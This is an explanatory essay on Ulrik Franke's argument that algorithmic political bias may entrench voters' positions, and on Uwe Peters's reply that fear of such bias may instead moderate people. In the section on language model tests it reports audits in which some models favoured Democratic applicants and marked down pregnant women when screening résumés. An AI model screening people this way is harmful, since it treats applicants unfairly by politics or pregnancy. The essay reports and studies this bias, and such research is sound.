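# Ulrik Franke's argument that algorithmic political bias entrenches political positions

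## Background: how an algorithm can discriminate by political orientation

Ulrik Franke's *Algorithmic Political Bias—an Entrenchment Concern* (2022) is a six-page commentary in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Franke, of RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, was responding to the philosopher Uwe Peters, who had argued in the same journal a few months earlier that software can treat people unfairly because of their politics. Franke finds that argument persuasive and adds a further risk, that such bias "exacerbates political entrenchment to the detriment of the polity." He means that people become fixed in their political positions, which harms the political community.

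Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defines algorithmic bias as a system's tendency to depart from a moral or other standard so that some people enjoy an unfair advantage over others because of their social identity. For example, a recruitment program that Amazon has since scrapped systematically marked down women's CVs. Algorithmic political bias is the kind based on the political orientation of a person, a group or a piece of content. Orientation here includes being liberal, conservative, moderate, Marxist or anarchist, though Peters mostly discusses the left and the right. Researchers do not agree on how to define fairness for algorithms, and Peters uses the dictionary definition, "impartial and just treatment".

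Peters then sets aside news feeds that favour content matching a user's politics and some moderation of political posts, since both might count as biased but whether either is unfair is open to dispute. Peters focuses instead on predictions and decisions that depend on political orientation where it ought to be irrelevant. For example, a screening program might rank a conservative's application to run an AI company in Silicon Valley below those of equally qualified rivals because few people in such posts have been conservatives. Or a program that a university uses to award scholarships might pass over liberal students whose grades are as good as anyone's.

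### Three sources of the bias

Peters uses the example of a hiring program built by supervised machine learning. Developers give the program past applicants' CVs, each marked suitable or unsuitable by a recruiter, and it finds the features that go with each mark. It then scores new applicants by those features. The procedure does not distinguish features that matter for the job from features that merely happened to accompany success. Following the philosophers David Danks and Alex London, Peters describes three ways political orientation can become one of the features the program uses.

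Mislabelled training data is one cause of algorithmic discrimination by political orientation. Recruiters who dislike the other political side, perhaps without being aware of it, may mark down applicants for a degree from a conservative college or a summer of volunteering for a party. A program trained on their ratings learns the pattern, although no recruiter stated such a rule.

Unrepresentative samples can also produce political bias, even when every label is correct. Peters imagines a program for AI jobs whose developers drew their data only from Silicon Valley, where both conservatives and the radical left are scarce. The program may then mark down applicants from either group. But scarcity alone is not enough, because a conservative cue lowers the score only if conservatives are rarer among the successful applicants than among the rejected ones. Peters also suggests that, because fewer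 than 18% of American professors are Marxists, a program sorting people into academics and non-academics would tend to misclassify Marxists as non-academics. The program may well make more mistakes about Marxists, since it has few examples to learn from. But if Marxists are rarer still outside universities, being a Marxist should count towards the label "academic".

The third source of bias is accurate data from an unequal society. Suppose the scholarship program's records are complete and correct, but come from a place where liberal students achieved less because of structural disadvantages. A liberal and a conservative then apply with the same grades and the same gender, and the program favours the conservative. Peters still calls the result biased, even though no human prejudice entered the training, arguing that everyone would call it biased if the word "liberal" were replaced by "female".

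The argument depends mostly on that comparison, which is open to the objection that people choose their politics in a way they do not choose their sex. Peters answers that political orientation seems to be partly biological, and that race and gender may sometimes be matters of choice. This reduces the difference but does not remove it. A better reason for the verdict is probably that the liberal applicant is put at a disadvantage because other liberals were, which seems unfair whether or not anybody chose to be a liberal.

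### Proxies

A hiring algorithm can discriminate by political orientation even though few applicants state their politics on a CV and a developer could delete the line if they did, because other entries correlate with political orientation and can stand in for it. Campaign work is an obvious example. Peters also lists publications, earlier jobs, the subject of a degree (philosophy leans liberal, economics conservative), links to social media accounts, and postcodes, since liberals cluster in cities and conservatives in the countryside. He cites a 2018 figure that about 43% of American recruiters consult social media when they assess applicants, and a program could process the same material. Even if its designers exclude political orientation, the program can produce nearly the same ranking from postcodes and degrees.

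Proxies are familiar from work on race and gender. An experiment in Rozado's (2026) report for the Manhattan Institute, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, gives an idea of their strength. Rozado had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman for promotions, loans, university places and other benefits, and swapped the gender labels so that each candidate's merits appeared under both. The models picked the woman in 56.4% of cases. When Rozado removed the explicit gender field but left the names as a proxy, the figure fell only to 54.1%.

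### Why political bias may be harder to notice

Peters thinks political bias differs from gender and racial bias in one important respect, which is that democratic societies have strong norms against sexism and racism in nearly every setting but no comparable norms against hostility to political opponents. Some of that hostility is useful, since it draws people into politics and gives marginal groups a way to fight back. It becomes a problem when it affects hiring, refereeing or grading. Peters cites surveys in which many academics openly said they would discriminate against colleagues of the opposite political persuasion, and observes that a similar admission about women would have caused an uproar.

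Peters draws several consequences for software. People who label training data are more likely to let political dislike affect the labels, and less likely to notice when they do. People have little motive to complain about bias that harms their political opponents. The law is also less settled on political bias than on bias by race or sex. The usual remedy of mixed development teams works less well, because radical leftists may not want to join an industry hostile to unions and regulation, conservatives may feel out of place in it, and a politically mixed team may quarrel. Peters does not need to claim that political bias is more common or more harmful than racial or gender bias, and explicitly leaves room for the opposite view.

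The main psychological evidence comes from a 2015 study by the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood. In one part, as Peters reports it, they used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair a group with positive or negative words. Democrats and Republicans linked the other party with negative words faster than participants linked African Americans with them. In another part, participants read the CVs of two students and decided which should receive a scholarship. Some CVs indicated the student's party and others the student's race. Most participants chose the student from their own party even when the other student had higher grades, and party affected the decisions of both Democrats and Republicans more than race did.

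The scholarship was hypothetical, so favouring one's own side cost participants nothing. Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024) put real money at stake in *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*, which the *Journal of Human Resources* published online in September 2025. They recruited 545 Democrats and 543 Republicans in the United States to act as employers. In each of 30 rounds, a participant had 100 cents and named the highest wage they would pay a worker, knowing only the worker's party, age, gender, race, education and country. One randomly chosen round counted for real money. If the participant's offer in that round exceeded a random market wage, the participant paid the market wage and earned a bonus that depended on the worker's actual performance.

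Participants offered supporters of the other party 7.5% less than supporters of their own, a gap almost 80% as large as the premium they offered for a college degree. They offered independents 2.5% less than supporters of their own party, which suggests that they were mainly penalising opponents, not rewarding allies. Among the 56% of participants who had hired people in real life, the gap between the two parties was 6.5%. Much of the gap was associated with mistaken beliefs about productivity. Each side thought the other was about 7 percentage points less productive, but the productivity of the two parties' workers did not differ significantly.

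These results support Peters on the strength of political bias, but they fit less well with the idea that it goes unnoticed. When Abel and colleagues asked afterwards, 38% of participants said that a worker's politics had been an important criterion. The penalty in that group was 17%, compared with less than 3% among the rest. We would expect people to admit discriminating where norms against political discrimination are weak, but their openness also makes the bias easier to find, at least for anyone who asks. Developers may overlook political bias mainly because nobody has told them to look for it, rather than because they cannot see it.

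### Hiding one's politics from a machine

A human recruiter can discriminate only on what they know, and people can hide their politics more easily than their sex or skin colour. Peters argues that software is removing this protection. Websites already infer political orientation from clicks, reading habits and Facebook "likes", including "likes" with no political content. An applicant who leaves every political cue off a CV might still face political discrimination if the screening program has access to such data.

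Peters's most striking evidence is a 2021 study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, published in *Scientific Reports* (not *Science*, as Peters's text has it). Kosinski trained a facial-recognition algorithm on photographs from Facebook and dating websites, then tested it on pairs of faces, one liberal and one conservative. It identified which was which in 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, 55% for human judges and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire. Accuracy was similar in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The task was easier than a recruiter's would be, because each pair contained one liberal and one conservative, while real applicants are assessed one at a time and many are neither. With a 28% error rate even on this easier task, the algorithm would be a poor guide to any one person's views. Used on thousands of applications, it could still skew the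 overall outcome, and the people it disadvantaged would have no way of knowing.

### Tests on language models

Peters shows how political bias could arise in hiring and scholarships, but his cases are hypothetical and do not establish that any working system has it. Since 2022, many employers have also started screening applicants with large language models. These models learn associations from large amounts of text and from later rounds of training, so the associations need not come from an employer's own past decisions.

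In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) tested such models with a political cue. They took 334 real résumés from information technology, teaching and construction, and added a sentence in which the applicant expressed pride in volunteering for either the Democratic or the Republican Party. They then asked each model whether the résumé suited the job category it had come from. They compared the true positive rate, the share of suitable résumés that the model accepted, between the two parties' versions.

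Anthropic's Claude favoured Democrats. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did so only for teaching jobs, where the gap was 30%, and Google's Bard showed no such bias. None of the three showed a detectable gap by race or gender. Veldanda and colleagues suspect that developers had already trained the most obvious prejudices out of the models, which is roughly what one would expect from Peters's point about norms. But Claude also marked down pregnant women and mothers returning from leave, even though pregnancy discrimination is illegal in the United States and widely condemned. The pattern may therefore depend more on which biases developers thought to test for than on the strength of the norms against them.

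It is hard to infer the size of the effect in real hiring from these results. Claude, the most biased of the three models, was also by far the least accurate, at 68% against about 94% for the other two. The political gaps were no longer statistically significant when the models first summarised each résumé and then judged the summary, even though up to about a third of Claude's and Bard's summaries still mentioned the party.

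All of these models are long obsolete, and newer ones may behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years on 24,024 pairs of résumés each, and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between generations. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they suspect that developers' attempts to correct earlier biases caused this. A lean towards Democrats in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of a lean in either direction now.

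Tests that would settle the matter are scarce. The 2025 and 2026 audits described here vary race, ethnicity or gender, but none varies party or ideology. *Beyond the Name* (2026), the closest recent work, tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés without names or other direct identifiers. It reports that the models could still infer applicants' sociocultural background from proxies in the remaining text. They did so perfectly when the cues were prominent, and differed from one another only when the cues were faint. Campaign work or a partisan employer is a prominent cue to politics, so there is little reason to expect political orientation to be much better hidden.

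If a widely used hiring tool had a political lean, applicants could not easily avoid it by applying elsewhere. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), 90% of American employers use AI tools to sort and rank applicants, and most of them buy from the same few vendors.

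## Franke's argument: from political labels to fixed positions

An applicant who suspects that screening software can detect their politics has a reason to change what it will find. Franke's concern starts from that reaction. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization*, a reply to Franke, reports the reasoning, which comes to five premises:

1. Algorithms increase the number of settings in which people face classification by their politics.
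2. In some of these settings the classification brings rewards or penalties, such as a job, a scholarship or the acceptance of an academic paper.
3. People adapt so as to fit the label that benefits them.
4. In adapting, they settle into firmer political positions than they would otherwise have held.
5. Firmer positions harm the polity, because voters then stop moving between parties when important goals go neglected.

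Franke claims only that this may happen. A weak premise therefore makes the risk smaller without showing that there is none.

The harm in the fifth premise differs from unfair treatment of an individual. A liberal student who loses a scholarship because of her politics is treated unjustly even if nobody finds out. But a bias that nobody suspects is unlikely to entrench anyone in the way Franke describes, because nobody reacts to it. A moderate who drifts into the favoured camp and gets a job is not disadvantaged by the bias, but the electorate may have one fewer open-minded voter.

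Franke's concern also differs from the familiar one that news feeds may harden people's views by showing them little they disagree with. Peters calls Franke's route indirect because it depends on how people perceive a political label and react to it. There is better evidence for the direct effect of feeds. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, describes a study published in *Science* in November 2025, in which researchers used a browser extension they had built to re-rank people's feeds on X. The re-ranking shifted users' political attitudes by about as much as several years of polarisation had in long-running American surveys. However, the experiment changed the order of people's feeds and not the political labels given to them, so it offers Franke's argument no direct support.

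### Hacking on classification

Franke takes the link between labels and behaviour from the philosopher Ian Hacking. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) asks what writers mean when they call something socially constructed. One of his examples is a book about women refugees in Canada. He takes the book to be about the classification "woman refugee", a kind of person that legislators, social workers, lawyers, activists and the women themselves created together. His reason is that there would be no point in announcing that social events drive women from their homes, since everyone knows that already.

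A classification like this has effects only in a particular setting, which Hacking calls its matrix. The matrix around the woman refugee includes court decisions, immigration hearings and newspaper articles, and physical things such as passports, airport counters and detention centres. A woman who falls outside the category may face deportation, go into hiding or marry to gain citizenship. She therefore learns which characteristics she must show and how she must live. Hacking argues that by living this way she gradually becomes a certain kind of person and comes to experience herself differently.

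Hacking calls such a category an interactive kind. People can find out how others classify them and act on it, whereas a quark stays the same whatever physicists call it. If enough people change, what experts believed about the group may become false, which Hacking calls a looping effect. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, describes this as a feedback loop in which people first react to the classification, and their changes may then lead experts to revise it. Franke's argument depends only on the first phase, which sociologists of crime had already studied as labelling theory.

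Peters summarises Hacking as saying that people may conform because they want to belong to a group, fear punishment for defying expectations, or like to do what others expect of them. People may also change to escape a label, and Peters builds an objection on this possibility. Matt Drabek observes in *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* (2009) that Hacking's own examples tend to be of people who accept the label and its norms. Franke also emphasises such people when he draws on Hacking.

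### From the refugee to the job applicant

In Peters's account, Franke suggests that software for hiring and similar decisions can become part of a matrix for political categories. The software may classify people as liberal or conservative from their digital footprints and treat them better or worse as a result. Someone who wants a job or a publication may then, in a phrase Franke borrows from Hacking, "learn what characteristics to establish". People who already hold the favoured position may signal it more strongly, and undecided or moderate people may adopt a more definite one.

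The first premise is well supported as a claim about what software can do, since, as Peters notes, algorithms can identify people's political orientation against their will. But the woman at the immigration hearing knows which category she has to fit, whereas an applicant rejected by a hiring program sees no label. The program may produce only a score, and it can mark down degrees from a conservative college without the word "conservative" appearing anywhere in it.

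Franke's mechanism can still operate if people come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the software favours one side. Peters notes that his own prediction of how people will react requires only that they believe in the labelling and the bias, and the same is true of Franke's. Not every applicant has to understand the system, either. Hacking allows that women who speak no English can acquire the characteristics of the category as members of a group. Careers advisers could have a similar effect on job applicants by telling everyone to put certain volunteer work on a CV and leave other work off.

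The evidence for rewards and penalties comes mainly from human employers. Abel and colleagues found wage penalties of 7.5% for supporters of the other party and 2.5% for independents, which give a rough idea of when taking a side would be financially better. If a share *p* of employers supports party A and the rest support party B, a supporter of A loses on average 7.5 × (1 − *p*) per cent of what a sympathetic employer would offer, while an independent loses 2.5% everywhere. Supporting A is the better choice only if *p* is more than two thirds. In an evenly divided job market, the partisan would lose 3.75% on average, more than the independent.

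The third premise is therefore most plausible for occupations in which most people share the same politics, and for people who have already decided they want to enter one of them. A student who wants an academic career has a fair idea of which politics will be welcome there, but one who plans to apply for fifty jobs in several industries does not, and would take a risk by choosing a side.

### From showing a position to holding it

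Peters objects to Franke's argument that people can display a political position without holding it, and that display alone would not stop them from changing their vote. Applicants have to signal their politics only where someone can identify them, and nobody can identify them in a polling booth. A moderate who volunteers for a party to please an employer can still vote as before. In Peters's view, Franke does not explain how the classification would make anyone truly more liberal or conservative.

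Part of the answer may be that people change by living the life their category requires, as Hacking's refugee does. Someone who takes up campaign work to improve their CV will also spend time with campaigners, hear their arguments and perhaps make friends among them. Peters maintains that people can signal an orientation convincingly only if they hold the beliefs that go with it. If he is right, anyone who has to keep up the signal for years is under some pressure to adopt those beliefs. We should expect the effect on job applicants to be much weaker than on refugees, though, because an asylum claim can take over a person's whole life, while campaign work for a CV may take only a few weekends.

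How easily a reward could change people's political views also depends on why they hold them. Franke's reference list, which PhilArchive reproduces, includes two works that bear on this. One is *Against Democracy* (2016) by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who calls citizens with little interest in politics and few firm opinions "hobbits", and those who follow politics the way fans follow a team "hooligans". Brennan observes that a person's view on gun control is a good guide to their view on the minimum wage, although the two are logically unrelated, and concludes that group loyalty explains much of what people believe about politics. If he is right, a change in incentives or in the company people keep could shift many of their political positions. In Brennan's terms, Franke's fourth premise would then describe hobbits becoming hooligans to advance their careers.

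Opinions can also cluster for better reasons. In the other work, *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers on 30 central philosophical questions and found that a few underlying factors predicted much of the variation in their answers. Some of the clustering presumably has a logical basis, since someone who thinks everything is physical has a reason to doubt that there is a God. But philosophers' views also correlated with their age, gender and nationality, which aren't evidence for those views. Political opinions probably cluster for a similar mixture of reasons. A job offer should have less effect on people whose views support one another than on people who picked up theirs from friends.

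### Nozick's zigzag

Franke draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick to argue that hardened positions harm the polity. In "The Zigzag of Politics", a chapter of *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick considers why electorates move back and forth between parties instead of settling on the best one. He argues that voters want more from politics than any one programme can contain. They care about liberty, equality, prosperity, security and help for people in need, but these goals compete for money and attention and sometimes conflict. A party that tried to pursue all of them at once would have no clear programme, so each party prioritises some and neglects others.

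Governments therefore have to pursue these goals at different times. For example, one government might cut taxes and regulation. After some years the gains from further cuts are small and public services have visibly declined, so voters elect a party that promises to repair them. That party overlooks other goals. Over several elections the electorate gets a combination of policies that no party ever proposed. Nozick would choose this process over permanently adopting any party's principles.

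Sanchez (2011), in *A Postscript on Nozick*, reads the chapter as fallibilist. On this reading, people who accept that their own view of justice may be mistaken have a reason to welcome democratic swings rather than insist on getting their way, at least within a certain range of views. The same limit applies to Franke's fifth premise, because some voters will never support a party that plans to abolish elections, and their refusal protects the zigzag.

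Scholars have disagreed about whether the chapter marks Nozick's departure from libertarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes Nozick as apparently repudiating parts of his earlier doctrine, though he played this down in a 2001 interview. Franke's argument does not depend on who is right, because a libertarian and a social democrat can both admit that their own party will overlook something.

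More importantly for Franke, Nozick was writing about the electorate as a whole. Nozick expected many people always to stick to their favourite programme, and thought the zigzag would continue as long as enough others moved. In Peters's account, Franke also points to swing voters, who change their vote over time. The damage from entrenchment should then depend less on how many voters have fixed positions than on what happens to the minority who don't.

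### When fixed voters produce a fixed government

A simple example, which is not Franke's, shows how this works. Of 100 voters, 45 always vote for party A, 45 always vote for party B and 10 are swing voters. Everyone votes, and a party needs 51 votes to win, so it has to attract at least six of the swing voters. The table shows what happens if some of them start always voting for the same party.

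| Swing voters who harden | Certain votes for A | Certain votes for B | Still swinging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 | 10 | Either party can win |
| 4 to A, 4 to B | 49 | 49 | 2 | Either party can win |
| 6 to A, 2 to B | 51 | 47 | 2 | A always wins |
| 6 to A, none to B | 51 | 45 | 4 | A always wins |

If eight of the ten voters harden and split evenly between the parties, the other two still decide the election if they agree, and produce a tie if they do not. If the eight split six to two in favour of A, A can never lose. A's six hardened voters are a majority, so they would fix the government even if the other four could still change their votes.

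Political scientists often use "entrenchment" to mean that office-holders have become hard to remove, for instance because they have redrawn electoral districts in their own favour. Franke's claim, as Peters reports it, is instead about the entrenchment of citizens' positions. The example shows that this can also make incumbents harder to remove, but only if positions harden more on one side than on the other.

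Hardening that occurs equally on both sides is still a loss by Nozick's standard. Governments may continue to alternate, but two people decide when they do, and the parties gain little by asking the other 98 what they think has been neglected. A permanent majority for A is worse, though perhaps not hopeless. The zigzag requires governments to pursue different goals in turn, and rival wings of a single party can arrange this to some extent, as the factions of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party did during its decades in power.

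If biased software favours liberals in one industry and conservatives in another, the hardening of political positions may roughly balance out. It would more likely be lopsided if most tools leaned the same way, which is conceivable when most employers buy from the same few vendors. The language models that Veldanda and colleagues tested are only slight evidence for this, since not all three favoured Democrats.

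### Do voters move, and should they?

Countries differ in how often voters change party, and so in how much entrenchment could damage. In *Polarization and the Decline of the American Floating Voter* (2017), the political scientist Corwin Smidt found that the share of Americans who voted for different parties in successive presidential elections had fallen to its lowest recorded level. Smidt attributed this largely to clearer differences between the parties, which leave fewer people undecided. In Britain, switching became more common. Edward Fieldhouse and colleagues report in *Electoral Shocks* (2020) that 43% of British voters changed party between the elections of 2010 and 2015, and about a third did so between 2015 and 2017.

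The British and the Americans were using many of the same websites in those years, so software is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The way the parties compete probably matters far more. An electorate can also harden a great deal without producing a fixed government. In the United States, the presidency changed parties in 2016, 2020 and 2024. This resembles the evenly divided case in the table, except that real elections can also depend on who stays at home. Even so, Franke's concern is more pressing in a country like the United States, where few voters still swing and the loss of a small number could decide who governs.

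Hardened positions have advantages too. Peters remarks in a footnote that entrenchment can make people more likely to achieve the political conditions they want. American women, for example, campaigned for the vote for more than seventy years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920, and would not have won it if they had reconsidered their position after every defeat. The zigzag also depends on committed people to keep a neglected programme alive until voters want it.

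Brennan's hobbits are a more serious difficulty. If the people who move between parties are mostly those who know least about politics, they may be reacting to petrol prices or a candidate's manner, and their movements need not correct anything. Nozick's argument allows for a good deal of ignorance, because a voter can notice that hospitals have got worse without understanding health policy. But it does require voters' movements to have some connection with what governments have done. This is also the best reason to worry about the entrenchment Franke describes. Unlike a voter who becomes loyal to a party after watching it govern, one who does so to get past a screening program is responding only to the job market and not to the party's record.

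## Peters's reply: people may escape the label instead

Peters thinks Franke's argument doesn't explain how a label could change people's beliefs and not only what they show an employer. He supplies an explanation, but then argues that in hiring and similar settings, people who fear a political label will often become more moderate, which is the opposite of what Franke expects.

### Labels implied by advertisements

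The explanation comes from marketing research. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) ran four experiments on people who believed a company had chosen an advertisement for them by tracking their browsing. In the first, 188 students planned a trip online and browsed for ten minutes. All then saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which offered "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

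According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to want a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students who thought the company had targeted them by age and gender were no more likely to want the coupon than those who had no explanation.

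Later experiments measured people's self-image directly. Participants who believed that their browsing had prompted an advertisement for a luxury watch rated themselves as more sophisticated. Those who believed the same about an environmentally friendly speaker rated themselves as "greener" and were more willing to give money to an environmental charity. This willingness to give matters most for Franke's argument, because it shows a changed self-image affecting behaviour unrelated to the product. As Oetting points out in *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves*, the researchers had not really targeted any of the advertisements, so the participants' belief was enough to produce the effect.

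Peters proposes that political content can work in the same way, and calls the process implied political labelling. Someone who notices that a website keeps recommending conservative articles may infer that an algorithm has classified them as conservative, and may come to see themselves as more conservative. Unlike a display for an employer, this change would persist when they vote in private.

Summers and colleagues did not test political labels. Peters sees little reason to doubt that such labels would have similar effects, since being "green" is already close to a political identity, but he calls for experiments. Political labels might work differently because most people take "green" and "sophisticated" as compliments, while "conservative" is a compliment to some and an insult to others.

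In the fourth experiment, the researchers advertised hot chocolate as a drink for either the outdoors or the indoors. The outdoor version had no effect on people uninterested in outdoor activities, but an advertisement correctly aimed at them could make them feel even less outdoorsy. If political labels work like this, they would do little to people they did not fit, but would make mild conservatives more conservative and mild liberals more liberal, which is close to what Franke means by entrenchment.

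However, Peters has moved the argument from hiring to websites. Rejected applicants see no personalised content from which to infer a label. Implied labelling therefore gives Franke another way to support his conclusion, but it does not explain how wanting a job would change anyone's beliefs. Implied labelling also depends on people realising that an algorithm chose the content for them. Oetting cites a 2015 report that fewer than one in ten people knew what the small blue triangle on targeted advertisements meant. This lack of awareness is probably a smaller obstacle on social media, where many users know that their feeds are personalised.

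### Evidence on political self-image

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a political label from an algorithm changes people's politics. In the closest work, described in PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018), a team including Strandberg asked participants for their views on prominent political issues, then showed them altered answers as if these were their own. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers.

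Their later answers moved in the same direction. Scientific American reports that some people who had favoured higher taxes became undecided or even came to oppose them, and that the shifts lasted up to a week. The shifts were larger when the researchers had asked participants to argue for the altered answer. Many of the participants followed politics closely, so the effect was not limited to people without real opinions.

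These results make it more plausible that people's politics can change when they learn, or think they learn, something about themselves. But participants believed they were looking at their own answers, which are harder to dispute than an algorithm's guess. The false answers also moved people away from their original views. If an algorithm's mistakes had the same effect, implied labels could loosen political positions as well as entrench them.

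Peters expects labels from software to be especially powerful. Hacking observed that people conform more readily to the expectations of authority figures, such as doctors. Peters cites psychological research in which people preferred automated advice to human advice and tended to disregard correct information that contradicted the automated advice.

People may lose that trust if they suspect the algorithm of political bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers led some American participants to believe that ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT was then less able to change their minds in conversation, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The experiment tested arguments, not labels, but people who discount the arguments of a program they consider biased would probably also discount what it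 implies about them. Implied labelling therefore works best on people who trust the algorithm, whereas Peters's case for moderation concerns people who fear that it is biased. The same person could belong to both groups, since they might trust a news site's recommendations but distrust an employer's software.

Experiments on social media feeds are less informative about labels than they may seem. Becker described a re-ranking study by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For a week during the 2024 American election campaign, they moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. On a scale from 0 to 100, seeing fewer such posts raised participants' average warmth towards the other party by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered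 it by 2.48. But 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and people cannot react to a label they have not noticed. The study tested exposure to hostile content and measured dislike of opponents, which is different from unwillingness to change one's vote.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' study (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, is slightly more relevant because its participants knew whether an algorithm was choosing their posts. In 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which the researchers attribute partly to people still following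 accounts they had found through it.

Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people said they supported or on hostility between the parties. If a personalised feed strongly labelled its users, we might expect seven weeks of using it to affect at least one of these. The result is only weak evidence against Peters's proposal, since users may not see a feed as a judgement about themselves, and the study was designed to test the effects of the content. The study does show that people's opinions can shift while their party identity stays the same.

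### Why cautious people might moderate

Peters replies to Franke that people may resist classification. He uses "looping effect" more narrowly than Hacking does, for cases in which people change so that the label no longer fits them and the classification has to be revised. For example, if many conservatives drop the habits that a hiring program uses to identify them, the features it learned to associate with conservatives stop being informative, and its developers have to retrain it.

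Peters's argument depends on the risk of having identifiable political views. Because software makes these views harder to hide, political bias can harm people in more areas of life. Strong views are probably easier to detect than mild ones, and opponents dislike them more. Applicants also cannot be sure which side each assessor favours. Since most people are averse to risk, Peters expects many to avoid fixed positions that clearly distinguish them from their opponents. He adds that people are increasingly tired of partisanship, which should make moderation more attractive anyway.

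Peters argues that people can change their politics more easily than their race or gender, so political bias, unlike racial or gender bias, may reduce the number of people who have the characteristic it targets. He also suggests that making people more aware of algorithmic political bias could help reduce polarisation.

The secret ballot is as much a problem for this argument as for Franke's. A committed partisan can delete old posts and remain just as committed. Peters answers that convincing signals require real beliefs, but that would apply to Franke's applicants as much as to people who want to look neutral.

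The comparison favours Franke in one respect. People look neutral mostly by avoiding activities such as posting about elections or joining a party, and a conservative who says nothing about politics at work has little occasion to rethink conservatism. Looking partisan requires activity, such as campaign work, that may change the person's views.

Peters could reply that staying silent about one's politics is no longer enough to hide them, because software can infer them from behaviour that seems unrelated. That is true, but if a program relies on someone's postcode or on face recognition, becoming more moderate will not help them much, since their address and most of their face will stay the same. People have a reason to change their minds only if the program relies on signs that would change with their views and are hard to fake. A long record of what someone reads may be the best example.

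Moderation brought about by fear also has drawbacks. Peters acknowledges that the process may "de-politicize" people as well as de-polarise them. Nozick's zigzag depends on voters noticing what a government is neglecting, and someone who stops following politics to protect their career may become less partisan without becoming any better at noticing such neglect.

### Predictable and unpredictable bias

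Franke and Peters may both be right, but about different job markets. A simple calculation with numbers invented for this report shows why. An applicant can show support for party A or party B, or stay neutral. Showing support scores 10 points if the assessor favours that party and loses 10 if the assessor favours the other, while neutrality scores 0. If the probability that the assessor favours A is *p*, showing support for A scores an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10.

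| Chance that the assessor favours A | Show A | Show B | Stay neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 80%, most applicants have good reason to show support for A. At 50%, showing either label is worth no more on average than staying neutral and risks losing 10 points, so a risk-averse person stays neutral. Cautious people also need better odds before they will take a side. If losses matter twice as much to someone as gains, showing A is worth 30*p* − 20, which is positive only if *p* is more than two thirds.

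Franke's outcome therefore fits a bias that people can predict, while Peters's fits one whose direction they cannot guess. The wage penalties that Abel and colleagues found also suggest this.

Risk aversion is a weaker reason for neutrality when people apply for many jobs and need only one. Suppose a neutral applicant has a 10% chance with each of ten employers, while a partisan has a 20% chance with five of them and no chance with the rest. Both can expect one offer on average. If the employers decide independently, the neutral applicant has a 65% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and the partisan has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵), so staying neutral brings no advantage here.

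The result changes if all ten employers use the same screening program and nobody knows which party it favours. The partisan then has either a 20% chance at every employer or no chance at all, and the probability of at least one offer falls to 45%. The neutral applicant still has 65%. Peters's argument is therefore strongest when a few vendors dominate the market and nobody knows which party their programs favour. But if applicants found out which party the main program favoured, the same market would give Franke's argument its strongest support, because one label would be an advantage with almost every employer.

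Predictable bias may also convert people instead of entrenching them. In the table's first row, a supporter of B who shows it loses 6 points on average. Hiding that support would avoid the loss, and switching to A would gain a further 6 points. The bias therefore gives A's supporters a reason to keep their position and B's supporters a reason to give theirs up. "Entrenchment" describes A's supporters well, but B's supporters who respond to the bias change their minds, or at least their behaviour, and might do so again if it were reversed. Conversion in one direction could still do more damage than entrenchment on both sides, since it could give A a permanent majority.

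### How people present themselves to software

Whether either prediction holds depends on what applicants think the software rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) provides the best evidence, from 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them, because they assumed that an AI would score analytical traits highly.

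In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. These differences are small, but they could change who gets a job. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

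A field test gave a similar result. The researchers advertised two event planner jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, identical except that one had an AI assessor and the other a human. Across 278 applications, the average score was 4.41 for the job with the AI assessor and 4.02 for the job with the human, although the researchers could not guarantee that freelancers saw the two advertisements at random.

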